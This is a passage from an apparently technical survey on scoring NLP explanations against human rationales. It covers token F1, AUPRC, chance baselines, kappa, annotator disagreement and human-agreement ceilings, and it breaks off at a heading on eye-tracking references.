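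The top k tokens can also lie far apart, which leads to very low scores on span measures. With k set to the human count on film reviews, Shapley values and MaRC, an earlier method by Brinner and Zarrieß, were about equally good at finding the words that people marked, with token F1 scores of 0.426 and 0.423. They differed mainly in how those words were grouped, with a span score of 0.020 for Shapley values and 0.118 for MaRC. MaRC lets neighbouring words influence each other's scores, so it tends to mark longer stretches of text, as people do.

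### AUPRC

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) takes every possible cutoff into account, so there is no need to choose k. Starting with the highest-scoring token, a program adds tokens one at a time and records precision and recall after each. It then plots precision against recall and measures the area under the curve. The area is 1 if every token the person marked ranks above every unmarked token.

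Suppose an attribution method ranks "ten" first in the sentence pair, "children" second and "Five" third. After one token, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After two, both are 0.5. After three, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1, and the remaining tokens add no area. Joining these points with straight lines, as ferret does, gives an area of 0.79. A common alternative averages the precision at the position of each human-marked token, which gives (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83.

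Because AUPRC uses only the order of the tokens, scores of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.01 for the top three words would give the same result as 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, even though the two explanations would look very different on a heat map. AUPRC also can't be used for a plain list of words, such as explanation A or B, unless the model also ranks the words.

Which model is best often depends on which of the three measures is used. Across about ten versions of their hate-speech classifiers on HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between IOU F1 and token F1, 0.50 between token F1 and AUPRC, and 0.01 between IOU F1 and AUPRC.

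They also trained two versions of one classifier, one on the words that most annotators had marked and one on every word that any annotator had marked. Token F1 was similar, at 0.504 for the majority version and 0.534 for the any-annotator version. But IOU F1 was 0.141 for the majority version and 0.495 for the any-annotator version, while AUPRC was 0.745 and 0.239. Some of the difference may come from the references, since they computed AUPRC against soft rationales. Even so, a paper could make either version look much better by reporting only IOU F1 or only AUPRC.

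### The chance baseline

A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing what random marks would score. If an explanation marks the same number of tokens as the person but chooses them at random, its token F1 will on average equal the share of the text that the person marked. In the sentence pair, where the person marked 2 of the 13 tokens, that average is 2/13, or 0.15. Marking all 13 tokens would score higher, at 0.27, because recall would be perfect.

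Random rankings have an AUPRC close to the share of marked tokens in long texts, and a higher one in short texts, where one lucky token near the top makes a big difference. On the sentence pair, random rankings would average about 0.31. DeYoung and colleagues published random scores alongside those of three attribution methods:

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
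| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |

Attention scores highest on CoS-E, at 0.606, but the random baseline there is 0.594. LIME also scores highest on CoS-E, at 0.544, which is below the random baseline. Attention's 0.506 on Evidence Inference is a much stronger result, because the relevant passages make up little more than 1% of each article and the random baseline is 0.014.

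The random score on CoS-E is higher than expected. People marked about 27% of the text, and a random ranking of a text that short should average about a third. DeYoung and colleagues don't discuss this gap. Whatever the cause, it is safer to compare methods with the random score from the same program than to estimate the chance score from the share of marked words.

The random score can also differ between papers that use the same dataset. On film reviews it is 0.259 in ERASER and 0.316 in Brinner and Zarrieß's results, perhaps because the two papers split the text into tokens differently. An AUPRC of 0.30 would therefore be above chance in ERASER but below it in Brinner and Zarrieß's results.

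Language models' word lists should also be compared with a baseline. Fayyaz and colleagues found that choosing as many words as the person had marked, but at random, gave an F1 of 0.27 on e-SNLI and 0.34 on FEVER. On FEVER, the freely chosen lists from all five of their models scored below 0.34, although the comparison slightly favors the random lists because they had the same length as the human rationale. On e-SNLI, all five models beat the random words, but the freely chosen lists from the three open models scored 0.36 to 0.39, while marking every word would score about 0.4.

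Cohen's kappa builds the correction for chance into the score:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tokens on which the explanation and the person agree, including the tokens that neither marked. p_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each marked as many tokens as before but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

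Explanations A and B both agree with the person on 11 of the 13 tokens, so p_o is 0.85 for each. A marks four tokens and the person marks two, so by chance they would both mark a token with probability (4/13) × (2/13) and both leave it unmarked with probability (9/13) × (11/13). These add up to a p_e of 0.63, which makes A's kappa 0.58. B marks only two tokens, so it would agree with the person more often by chance. Its p_e is 0.74, which lowers its kappa to 0.41.

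Llama-3-8B, another model that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, marked "children" and "playing". It agreed with the person on nine of the 13 tokens, or 69%, because both left most of the text unmarked. Its kappa is −0.18 because it marked neither of the words the person chose.

Unlike token F1, kappa changes with the length of the text. With the same marks in a 130-token text, A's token F1 would still be 0.67, but its kappa would rise from 0.58 to 0.66. In long documents with short rationales, the two scores are nearly equal, so the correction for chance matters mainly in short texts or where people mark a large share of the words.

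## How much do people disagree about rationales?

The scores that compare an explanation with a human rationale can also compare two people's rationales. DeYoung and colleagues did this for six of the seven ERASER datasets and got kappas between 0.62 and 0.85. Muscato and colleagues report agreement between people for HateXplain and for HateBRXplain, a set of Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Brandl and Eberle report it for RaFoLa, a set of news articles about forced labour, and for Climate-Fever, a set of claims about climate change.

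| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | ERASER team member with existing marks | kappa 0.85 |
| e-SNLI | Each of three annotators with their majority | kappa 0.74 |
| MultiRC | ERASER team member with existing marks | kappa 0.73 |
| Movie Reviews | Each of two annotators with their majority | kappa 0.71 |
| CoS-E | ERASER team member with existing marks | kappa 0.62 |
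| BoolQ | Each of three crowd workers with their majority | kappa 0.62 |
| Climate-Fever | Pairs among three annotators | kappa 0.36 |
| HateBRXplain | Two experts | alpha 0.62, IOU 0.67 |
| HateXplain | Two or three crowd workers | alpha 0.49, IOU 0.35 |
| RaFoLa | Two annotators | IOU 0.73 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the disagreement between annotators and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, but it works with any number of annotators. IOU does not correct for chance. On HateXplain, an IOU of 0.35 means two annotators typically share about a third of the words either of them marked. They agree no better on the labels, for which Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46.

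### Agreement with a majority

Three of the ERASER figures compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes the annotator's own vote, which inflates agreement. For example, the three people who marked the film review have an average token F1 of 0.67 when compared with their majority rationale ("horrendous" and "waste any more words"), but 0.34 when compared with each other.

The Movie Reviews figures seem to have this problem. The two annotators had an average recall of 0.99 and an average precision of 0.69 against their majority vote. If a word needs both votes to be included, each annotator has marked every word in the majority, so a recall that high is almost automatic. If DeYoung and colleagues counted this way, only about 69% of the words one annotator marked were also marked by the other, and the F1 between the two would be nearer 0.69 than the published 0.80.

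Agreement scores can also depend on how empty rationales are counted. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), annotators highlighted words only in tweets that they considered explicitly hateful. Measures of agreement usually need the same number of annotations for every text, so the researchers treated the missing rationales as rationales with no marked words. RaFoLa's IOU of 0.73 may depend on a similar choice. Only 43% of its articles have any label, and the IOU would be too high if articles that neither person marked were counted as perfect agreement.

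### Easy and hard tasks

FEVER and Climate-Fever both involve checking claims against Wikipedia, but their kappas are 0.85 and 0.36. FEVER's annotators had few choices to make, because they marked whole sentences and because DeYoung and colleagues had removed every claim with evidence in more than one document. The FEVER figure is not very precise, since it comes from only 24 documents, but the gap between the two kappas is large.

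For Climate-Fever, Brandl and Eberle had three annotators mark individual words in 520 passages that a search system had retrieved for 104 real claims. One claim is "The polar bear population has been growing", which gives no period or place. Some of the passages cover a specific period, and one mentions bears without saying they are polar bears. Annotators have to decide whether a passage is about the claim before marking any words. Two annotators who mark the same word also count as disagreeing in the kappa if one thinks it supports the claim and the other thinks it refutes it.

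People also agree less about rationales when linking the text to the label takes knowledge that isn't in the text. For example, CoS-E has a question about where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is "bus depot". A person could mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both, and no choice is clearly better because the question doesn't include the fact that people queue for buses.

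### Why two people mark different words

We can't tell from an agreement score why two rationales differ. Some annotators are careless, like the crowd workers who marked only the first word of each text. Others find the same evidence but mark different amounts of text. If one person marks "horrendous" and another marks "extraordinarily horrendous", the token F1 is 0.67, even though both people have the same reason for the label.

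Two people can also choose different evidence when either piece would be enough. For example, one annotator marked only "extraordinarily horrendous" in a film review, while another marked only "waste any more words on it".

Sometimes people disagree about what the text means or what is wrong with it. Muscato and colleagues quote a HateXplain post that insults people who support illegal immigration and Muslim refugees. Two annotators labelled it hateful, and both marked "illegal" but not "idiot". The third labelled it offensive and marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees", but not "illegal". Better instructions might settle where a marked phrase should end, but they wouldn't necessarily settle whether this post attacks a religious group or crudely insults political opponents.

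### Disagreement between experts

Experts can disagree as much as crowd workers do. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) had two specialists in human rights law read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant had invoked, the lawyers predicted whether the court would find a violation and marked the facts behind their prediction. Across the 76 case-article pairs, the mean kappa for the marked facts was 0.24, and only 13 pairs scored above 0.4.

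Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the lawyers had helped write the guidelines and had practised on ten other cases. One lawyer did mark more text than the other, averaging 485 words per pair compared with 373. But agreement varied most clearly with the question they were asked. When the court's database had left out an allegation, usually because it was a secondary one, the mean kappa was 0.09, compared with 0.28 otherwise. For Article 6, the right to a fair trial, it was 0.15, compared with 0.26 for other articles. Article 6 has many parts, and the lawyers didn't know which part the applicant was relying on. They also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs.

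These are correlations in a small sample, but they suggest that a more specific question would have raised agreement. Xu and colleagues also report the surprising result that the lawyers' marks agreed more when their predictions differed (0.34) than when they were the same (0.23). They suggest that the lawyers picked the same facts but interpreted them differently. However, according to their description of the coding, the higher figure belongs to cases where the predictions were the same, which would reverse the finding and make it unsurprising.

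Legal experts also need time to agree on what makes a good rationale. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), four experts wrote guidelines for judging rationales in cases from the same court. They labelled three decisions independently, met to discuss their disagreements and revised the guidelines, then repeated the process with nine more decisions. Among other things, they had to define when a rationale "supports" a conclusion.

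ERASER has no comparable figure for medicine, because only one professional marked each Evidence Inference article. DeYoung and colleagues expected agreement to be high because the annotators were experts. The legal results are a reason to measure agreement instead of assuming it is high, although whether a drug trial reported a significant effect is a much narrower question than whether a court trial was fair.

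### Rationales from different demographic groups

If people's backgrounds influence what they mark as evidence, a reference rationale will depend on who the annotators were. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard tested this in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* with 744 crowd workers in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). The workers labelled texts and marked the evidence for their labels, and each group annotated every text once.

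The researchers compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same label, to separate disagreement about evidence from disagreement about labels. This left 209 of 480 customer reviews from the DynaSent dataset, 152 of 263 film-review excerpts from SST-2, and 161 of 500 CoS-E questions. White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to those of other groups. Young Black annotators' rationales were the least similar on both sentiment datasets, but not on CoS-E.

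Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the groups' rationales with explanations of 16 language models from the BERT generation. On the sentiment datasets, the explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger annotators of the same ethnicity, but on SST-2 they matched young white annotators better than older white annotators. With one of the two attribution methods, the average token F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. The gap did not shrink in larger models. A model that predicted a group's labels well didn't necessarily match its rationales well, so checking accuracy by group could miss the gap in rationale agreement.

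Each group supplied only one annotation per text, so the study has no measure of agreement within a group. We can't tell, for example, whether two young Black annotators would agree with each other more than either would with an older white annotator. The researchers also replaced people whose survey answers didn't match the ethnicity they were recruited under, most often people recruited as Latino who described themselves as white. The results are good evidence that the choice of annotators can affect a plausibility score, but weaker evidence that each group has its own way of marking text.

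### The same label for different reasons

Two people may mark the same word for different reasons, so some researchers ask annotators to write their reasons down. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of such explanations for natural language inference, LiveNLI and VariErr. They sorted the explanations with LiTEx, a scheme with eight categories of reasoning. Six categories cover reasoning from the text, such as noting that the premise doesn't mention something, and two cover reasoning from knowledge of the world.

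In one LiveNLI example, the premise is that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in agency management, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators chose "contradiction" for different reasons. One argued that the author had evidence for the hunches, so they were probably realistic, while the other wrote that the text never called them unrealistic. A third annotator gave much the same reason as the second, that the text doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic, but chose "neutral".

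Hong and colleagues compared four annotators in each dataset. All four chose the same label for 44% of the VariErr items and 22% of the LiveNLI items. Even on these items, an average of only 76% of annotator pairs in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI gave reasons that fell into the same category.

They also found that people who gave the same kind of reason tended to agree more on the label than people who chose the same label did on the kind of reason. They conclude that reasoning varies more than labelling. The categories of reason may explain part of this, because some are used mostly with one label. For example, most explanations that something is missing from the premise support "neutral".

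A person's reason can also change while the label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 pairs of sentences whose premises were image captions. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the image itself, explaining their answer each time. The paper compares 850 pairs of explanations from the 170 items where the pattern of disagreement changed. Annotators kept both the label and the reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but gave a new reason in another 157.

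The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When they judged the captions, their confidence averaged 5.4 on items where all five agreed and 4.7 on items where they split three to two. They were a little less sure when others disagreed with them, but they didn't seem to be guessing.

### Alternatives to the majority vote

A majority vote discards words that only a minority of annotators marked. Brandl and Eberle discarded even more from their SST-2 references by using only rationales from annotators who had chosen the correct label. With two annotators, a majority isn't well defined. A word that one of them marked has a share of 0.5, so the reference contains either every word that anyone marked or only the words that both marked, depending on whether a share of 0.5 counts as a majority.

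One alternative is the union, which keeps every word that any annotator marked. It includes all the evidence people found, but also every careless mark. A soft rationale keeps the same words but weights each by the fraction of annotators who marked it, so a stray mark from one of three annotators gets only 1/3. However, it doesn't record which words were marked together. If half the annotators mark one phrase and the other half mark another, every word in both phrases gets 0.5, just as it would if half marked both phrases and half marked neither. Keeping a separate reference for each annotator preserves this information, but it produces several scores for each explanation.

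The post about immigration shows how much this choice can matter. Muscato and colleagues print the explanations of two classifiers, one trained on majority marks and the other on soft rationales. The first explanation has six words and the second has the same six plus "culture", "refugees" and "idiot". Their token F1 scores against each possible reference are:

| Reference | Classifier trained on majority marks | Classifier trained on soft rationales |
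|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Union | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Annotator 1, who chose "hateful" | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Annotator 2, who chose "offensive" | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Annotator 3, who chose "hateful" | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The first explanation is exactly the majority rationale, and the second is exactly the union. Each classifier also gives the same label as the annotators whose rationales its explanation most resembles. Scoring against each reference separately shows this, while a single score against the majority would only make the second classifier look worse.

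### Training on different versions of the same marks

Muscato and colleagues tested these choices on HateXplain and HateBRXplain, using the attention weights of BERT classifiers as the explanations. They used two existing methods of training on human rationales. The first, from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025), penalises the classifier when its attention differs from the human marks. The second trains the classifier to predict hidden parts of the rationale before it learns the labels.

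The table below gives results for the first method. The two soft versions use different penalty formulas, and both also use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label.

| Marks used in training | HateXplain token F1 | HateXplain AUPRC | HateBRXplain token F1 | HateBRXplain AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
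| Randomly sampled tokens | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
| Soft, KL divergence | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

On HateXplain, one soft version scored best on both token F1 and AUPRC. The majority version scored higher than the union version on token F1 but lower on AUPRC. On HateBRXplain, the majority version scored best on both measures. With the other training method, a soft version scored higher than the majority version on HateXplain's token F1 (0.552) but far lower on AUPRC (0.435).

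Muscato and colleagues conclude that both kinds of measure favour softer representations, but their plausibility results only partly support this. The other soft version had the lowest token F1 in the table on both datasets, so the penalty formula mattered at least as much as the marks. They also trained each version with a single random seed, so some of the smaller gaps could be luck. This is a concern because the version trained on randomly sampled tokens had the highest IOU F1 on HateXplain, at 0.557.

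The difference between the datasets makes some sense. HateXplain's annotators disagreed more, so a majority vote discards more of what they marked. The two HateBRXplain experts agreed fairly well, so a soft rationale can add less.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

The traditional view is that disagreements between annotators are mistakes, and that a majority vote removes most of them. There is some evidence for this. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which presents a multilingual hate-speech dataset, reports that agreement on rationales rose after annotators received more guidance and marked the texts again. But guidance can raise agreement either by correcting mistakes or by teaching everyone the same convention, such as always marking the whole phrase. A shared convention makes scores more consistent, but it doesn't mean the earlier marks were wrong.

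Eilertsen and colleagues looked for mistakes in HateXplain's labels. Their classifier disagreed with the dataset on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and two researchers with experience in hate speech judged the dataset's label doubtful in 335 of these. Some posts labelled "normal" contained insults aimed at a group. Because the dataset has no rationales for normal posts, a post wrongly labelled normal also lacks the evidence that people would have marked. The review covered only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, so it can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are in the whole dataset.

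The opposing view is that disagreement often reflects real differences between people. Muscato and colleagues argue that a majority vote can discard the judgments of the people best placed to notice subtle harm. If disagreement were mostly careless error, individual annotators shouldn't have consistent habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a classifier to identify which of the four VariErr annotators had written an explanation and chosen its label. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person.

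So the differences are not all random, but a consistent habit may not reflect a different view of the evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the annotators also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used words such as "might". Similarly, a person marking rationales might always include the adverb, and we would learn little from that habit about why they chose the label.

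Some disagreement between annotators is noise and some reflects reasonable differences in judgement, so it makes sense to treat the two differently. Training and precise instructions can reduce careless marks and arbitrary decisions about when to stop marking, with little loss. But averaging over annotators who read a hateful post differently, or who chose different pieces of sufficient evidence, penalises explanations that some people would find convincing.

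The marks alone are not enough to tell these cases apart. VariErr includes four validity judgements for each of its 1,933 explanations, and the same method could work for highlights. An unusual rationale belongs in the reference if other annotators accept it when they see it, and is probably a mistake if they all reject it. On contested posts, annotators may reject each other's reasons because their values differ, so keeping a separate reference for each person would be safer.

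## What is the highest score an explanation can reach?

Token F1 runs from 0 to 1, but people rarely score 1 against each other's rationales. Researchers therefore often judge explanations against a human ceiling, the score one person's rationale gets against other people's. Despite its name, an explanation can score above this ceiling. Scores also depend on how many words a method has to mark and on how much of the evidence the reference includes.

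### Ceilings based on human agreement

Suppose three people mark words in the same text. Ann marks a and b, Ben marks b and c, and Cal marks b and d. Any two of them share one of their two marked words, so the token F1 between them is 0.50. The majority rationale contains only b. Each person has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 against it, which gives a token F1 of 0.67.

The score rose because the vote removed the word that only one person had marked. An explanation that marks only b scores 1 against the majority, but it averages 0.67 when scored against each person separately, which is the highest average any choice of words can reach.

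Counting a person's own vote can inflate the ceiling further. Suppose Cal had marked a and c instead. Every word would then have two votes, so the majority rationale would be a, b and c, and each person would score 0.80 against it. The F1 between any two people would still be 0.50. Without Ann's vote, only c would have two votes, and Ann didn't mark c, so her score would fall to 0.

DeYoung and colleagues' human F1 scores for BoolQ (0.62), Movie Reviews (0.80) and e-SNLI (0.80) are inflated in this way. Their scores for FEVER (0.87), MultiRC (0.75) and CoS-E (0.65) are not, because they were calculated by comparing new marks with existing ones.

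Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they test models against brain activity, which varies from person to person. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives the ceiling as a range. The upper end is the best score any prediction could get against all the participants. The lower end is the score researchers get when they find the best prediction for everyone except one participant and test it on the person they left out.

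In the original example, the upper end is 0.67. To find the lower end, we leave out Ann. The best match for Ben and Cal is b, c and d, which scores 0.80 against each of them but 0.40 against Ann. The range is therefore 0.40 to 0.67, and the agreement between two people falls inside it.

The ceiling also depends on whose marks are the reference. For *LiTEx* (2025), two new annotators marked 201 e-SNLI items after reading the label and a written explanation. Their average IOU was 0.889 with each other, but 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. The new annotators' agreement with each other would therefore be too high a ceiling for explanations scored against the original highlights. Both annotators also knew from the written explanation which reason to look for, which probably made them agree more.

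### Limits from a fixed length

An explanation of k words can share at most min(k, h) words with a human rationale of h words, so its token F1 can't exceed 2 × min(k, h) / (k + h). For a five-word explanation and a two-word human rationale, the maximum is 4/7, or about 0.57. An explanation can score above the human ceiling, but not above this limit.

Mathew and colleagues use the top five tokens as the explanation for every HateXplain post, because annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per post on average. This cutoff still limits the score, because rationales vary in length. If half the posts had two marked tokens and half had nine, the average would be 5.5, but a perfect ranking cut off at five tokens would score 0.57 on the short rationales and 0.71 on the long ones, or 0.64 overall.

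The highest token F1 that Mathew and colleagues report is 0.506, for the attention weights of a small recurrent network trained on human rationales. The same weights score 0.841 on AUPRC, a measure that doesn't depend on a cutoff. The two measures aren't on the same scale, but the gap suggests that the network ranked words better than its F1 implies.

One alternative is to keep every word that scores above a threshold, so the length can vary. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared thresholds with fixed lengths in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*. On HateXplain, thresholds raised token F1 from 0.39 to 0.44 for integrated gradients and from 0.58 to 0.60 for attention, but lowered it from 0.38 to 0.35 for gradient times input. On a dataset of mixed Hindi and English posts, fixed lengths did better for all four methods they tested.

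A threshold can also limit how many words an explanation selects. Qureshi and colleagues rescale the scores in each text to sum to 1, so at most nine words can score above the 0.1 threshold, even if a person marked more.

### Evidence missing from the reference

The more evidence the reference leaves out, the lower a thorough explanation scores. Suppose the reference contains a fraction c of the words that people would accept as evidence. An explanation that selects all of the evidence and nothing else has a recall of 1 and a precision of c, so its token F1 is 2c / (1 + c).

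The original and exhaustive marks in ERASER give a rough estimate of c. If the exhaustive marks contain all the evidence, c for Movie Reviews is 7.45% / 19.1%, or 0.39, and an explanation that found all the evidence would score only 0.56 against the original marks. For Evidence Inference, the same calculation gives 0.47.

An explanation could still score 1 by leaving out the same evidence as the original annotator. A system trained on those annotations may learn to do this, for example if annotators tend to stop after the opening paragraph. It would then score higher than a system that found more of the evidence.

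Incomplete marking also lowers the human ceiling, because two people who each mark only some of the evidence will often choose different parts. If the people whose agreement sets the ceiling marked as selectively as the reference annotators did, the ceiling already includes much of this penalty, and a separate correction would count it twice.

### Rescaling a score

A rescaled score shows how far an explanation has got from chance to the human ceiling:

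rescaled score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

It is 0 at chance and 1 at the human ceiling. ERASER's BERT-to-BERT extractor had a token F1 of 0.812 on FEVER and 0.134 on BoolQ. As the chance baseline, we can use the share of text that people marked, about 0.20 for FEVER and 0.07 for BoolQ:

FEVER: (0.812 − 0.20) / (0.871 − 0.20) = 0.91

BoolQ: (0.134 − 0.07) / (0.617 − 0.07) = 0.12

So even in 2019, a supervised extractor came close to human agreement on one dataset but was barely better than chance on another. Dividing the BoolQ score by the ceiling without subtracting chance would have given 0.22, nearly twice the rescaled score.

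The rescaled score of 0.91 is imprecise because the FEVER ceiling is an average over 24 documents. Their F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.197, which gives the average a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Ceilings within that margin would put the rescaled score between about 0.82 and 1.04, so we can't tell whether the extractor was below human agreement.

For BoolQ, the ceiling is too high because it counts people's own votes, which makes the rescaled score too low. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* makes the same point about brain data, where including each participant in the average raises the ceiling and gives a more conservative result. But even lowering the BoolQ ceiling to 0.50 would raise the rescaled score only to 0.15.

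Rescaling makes sense only if the score, the chance baseline and the ceiling all use the same measure, the same kind of reference and similar texts. A human kappa can't be the ceiling for a model's F1. A human F1 can't be the ceiling for AUPRC either, because annotators mark words without ranking them.

In the FEVER results of Fayyaz and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 was 0.43 when they told it how many words to choose, and random words scored 0.34. With the ceiling of 0.87 from DeYoung and colleagues, the rescaled score is 0.18. It rises to 0.35 if the chance baseline is 0.20 instead of 0.34. Neither rescaled score means much, because the ceiling comes from people who marked whole sentences, while GPT-4 Turbo chose single words.

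Agreement figures in the same table can also measure different things. Mihaila lists an alpha of 0.84 for SST-2, 0.64 for CoLA and 0.46 for HateXplain. The SST-2 and CoLA figures come from two people checking rationales drafted by a language model, while the HateXplain figure is the published agreement on the dataset's labels. Comparing these figures therefore can't show that people agree more about evidence for sentiment than about evidence for hate speech.

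A simpler option is to leave the scores as they are and draw the ceiling on the graph, as *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* does. Adding a line for chance would show the same range without combining uncertain figures into one number.

### Recent systems above the human ceiling

Some recent systems have scored higher against human rationales than human annotators score against each other. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, had two people mark the evidence in each of 186 texts paired with Czech or Slovak claims. The average F1 between the two sets of marks was 0.48. Two open language models, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Qwen3 14B, scored 0.55 and 0.56 against one of the sets. Simple baselines, such as marking words that also appear in the claim, scored below 0.18.

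All the models matched the other set of human marks less well. The models had to copy the evidence exactly, and Jarolím and colleagues left out texts where a model failed. One model failed on 61.8% of the texts. If failures were more common on hard texts, the remaining texts would be easier than the full set used for the human score. A fairer test would recalculate human agreement on only the texts each model completed.

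Jarolím and colleagues also score the models on each text against whichever of the two annotators gives the higher F1. This is reasonable if either annotator's evidence is acceptable, but the resulting scores can't be compared with the human score of 0.48, which was calculated without choosing the better match for each text.

Muscato and colleagues report an average IOU between people of 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on HateBRXplain, which corresponds to a token F1 of at most about 0.52 and 0.80. Their best classifiers scored 0.681 on HateXplain, above this ceiling, and 0.745 on HateBRXplain, below it. The HateXplain classifier seems to be well above human agreement, but the human figure compares individuals with each other, while the classifier's score appears to use a merged reference. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, merging alone raised the score from 0.50 to 0.67.

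Language models still fall short of people on some related tasks. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, found that models agreed only moderately with skilled annotators when marking propaganda techniques, translation errors and errors in text generated from data. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026) reported that people agreed with each other on where translation errors were significantly more than models agreed with them. Marking errors differs from marking evidence for a label, but both tasks involve choosing exact stretches of text.

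### What a score above the ceiling means

Suppose each person independently has a 70% chance of marking a certain word. Two people will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system that always marks the word will agree with a person 70% of the time, which is above the human ceiling of 58%, because it always makes the more common choice.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who chose between two labels partly at random, then trained a simple model on 1,000 examples, half labelled by each annotator. On new examples, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators themselves.

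Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, how much their standards differed, how much information the model lacked, and whether the model's choices were noisy. The model beat human agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Its advantage grew as the annotators' standards diverged, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It fell below human agreement mainly when it lacked information that the annotators used.

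Scoring above the ceiling therefore doesn't mean a system is better than people at finding evidence. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, for tasks with a correct answer, a model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if the model is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one whenever the human label is wrong. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes may not meet this condition. Rationales also often have no single correct set of words against which to measure accuracy.

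High scores are also less impressive where people disagree a lot. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) found that models could outscore people when the correct labels were uncertain, but did much worse than people when the labels were clear. A system that beats the human ceiling only on texts where annotators disagree may just be good at predicting the most popular choice. Researchers can check for this by reporting results separately for texts on which annotators mostly agreed.

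### Saturated rating scales

Ratings have a fixed maximum too, and fluent explanations often come close to it. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated a language model's descriptions of legal issues in court judgments on scales from 1 to 5. On the 28 issues that both rated, their average ratings for whether the issue was stated at the right level of generality were 4.75 and 4.32. They gave the same rating 64.3% of the time and were within one point of each other 92.9% of the time, but agreement within one point is almost guaranteed when nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5.

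Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all ratings are the same. Suppose two people rate 28 explanations and each gives one 4 and 27 fives. If they give the 4 to the same explanation, kappa is 1. If they give it to different explanations, they still agree on 26 of the 28, but kappa is −0.04. *From Judgments to Issues* therefore relies on Gwet's AC2, which also corrects for chance agreement, and reports values of at least 0.93 on every scale. These values show that the annotators agreed the text was good, but not that a better explanation would have received a higher rating than a good one.

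If one method already averages 4.9, a better method can gain at most 0.1, and small differences between raters could hide the improvement. Adding poor explanations can show whether raters use the whole scale. Muscato and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect rationales in a set of 40 posts, and the five raters' plausibility scores for one post ranged from 1 to 4. But adding poor explanations doesn't let a better method gain more than 0.1. To distinguish two good methods, researchers can use texts that are harder to explain or ask raters to choose between two explanations of the same output.

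## Can eye movements serve as the human reference?

People who mark a rationale have to decide what counts as evidence, and a change in their instructions can double the amount they mark. Eye tracking instead records where people look while they do the task, so they don't have to mark anything, and every word gets a graded weight rather than a yes or no. However, people look at words for many reasons besides their value as evidence.

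### From eye movements to word weights

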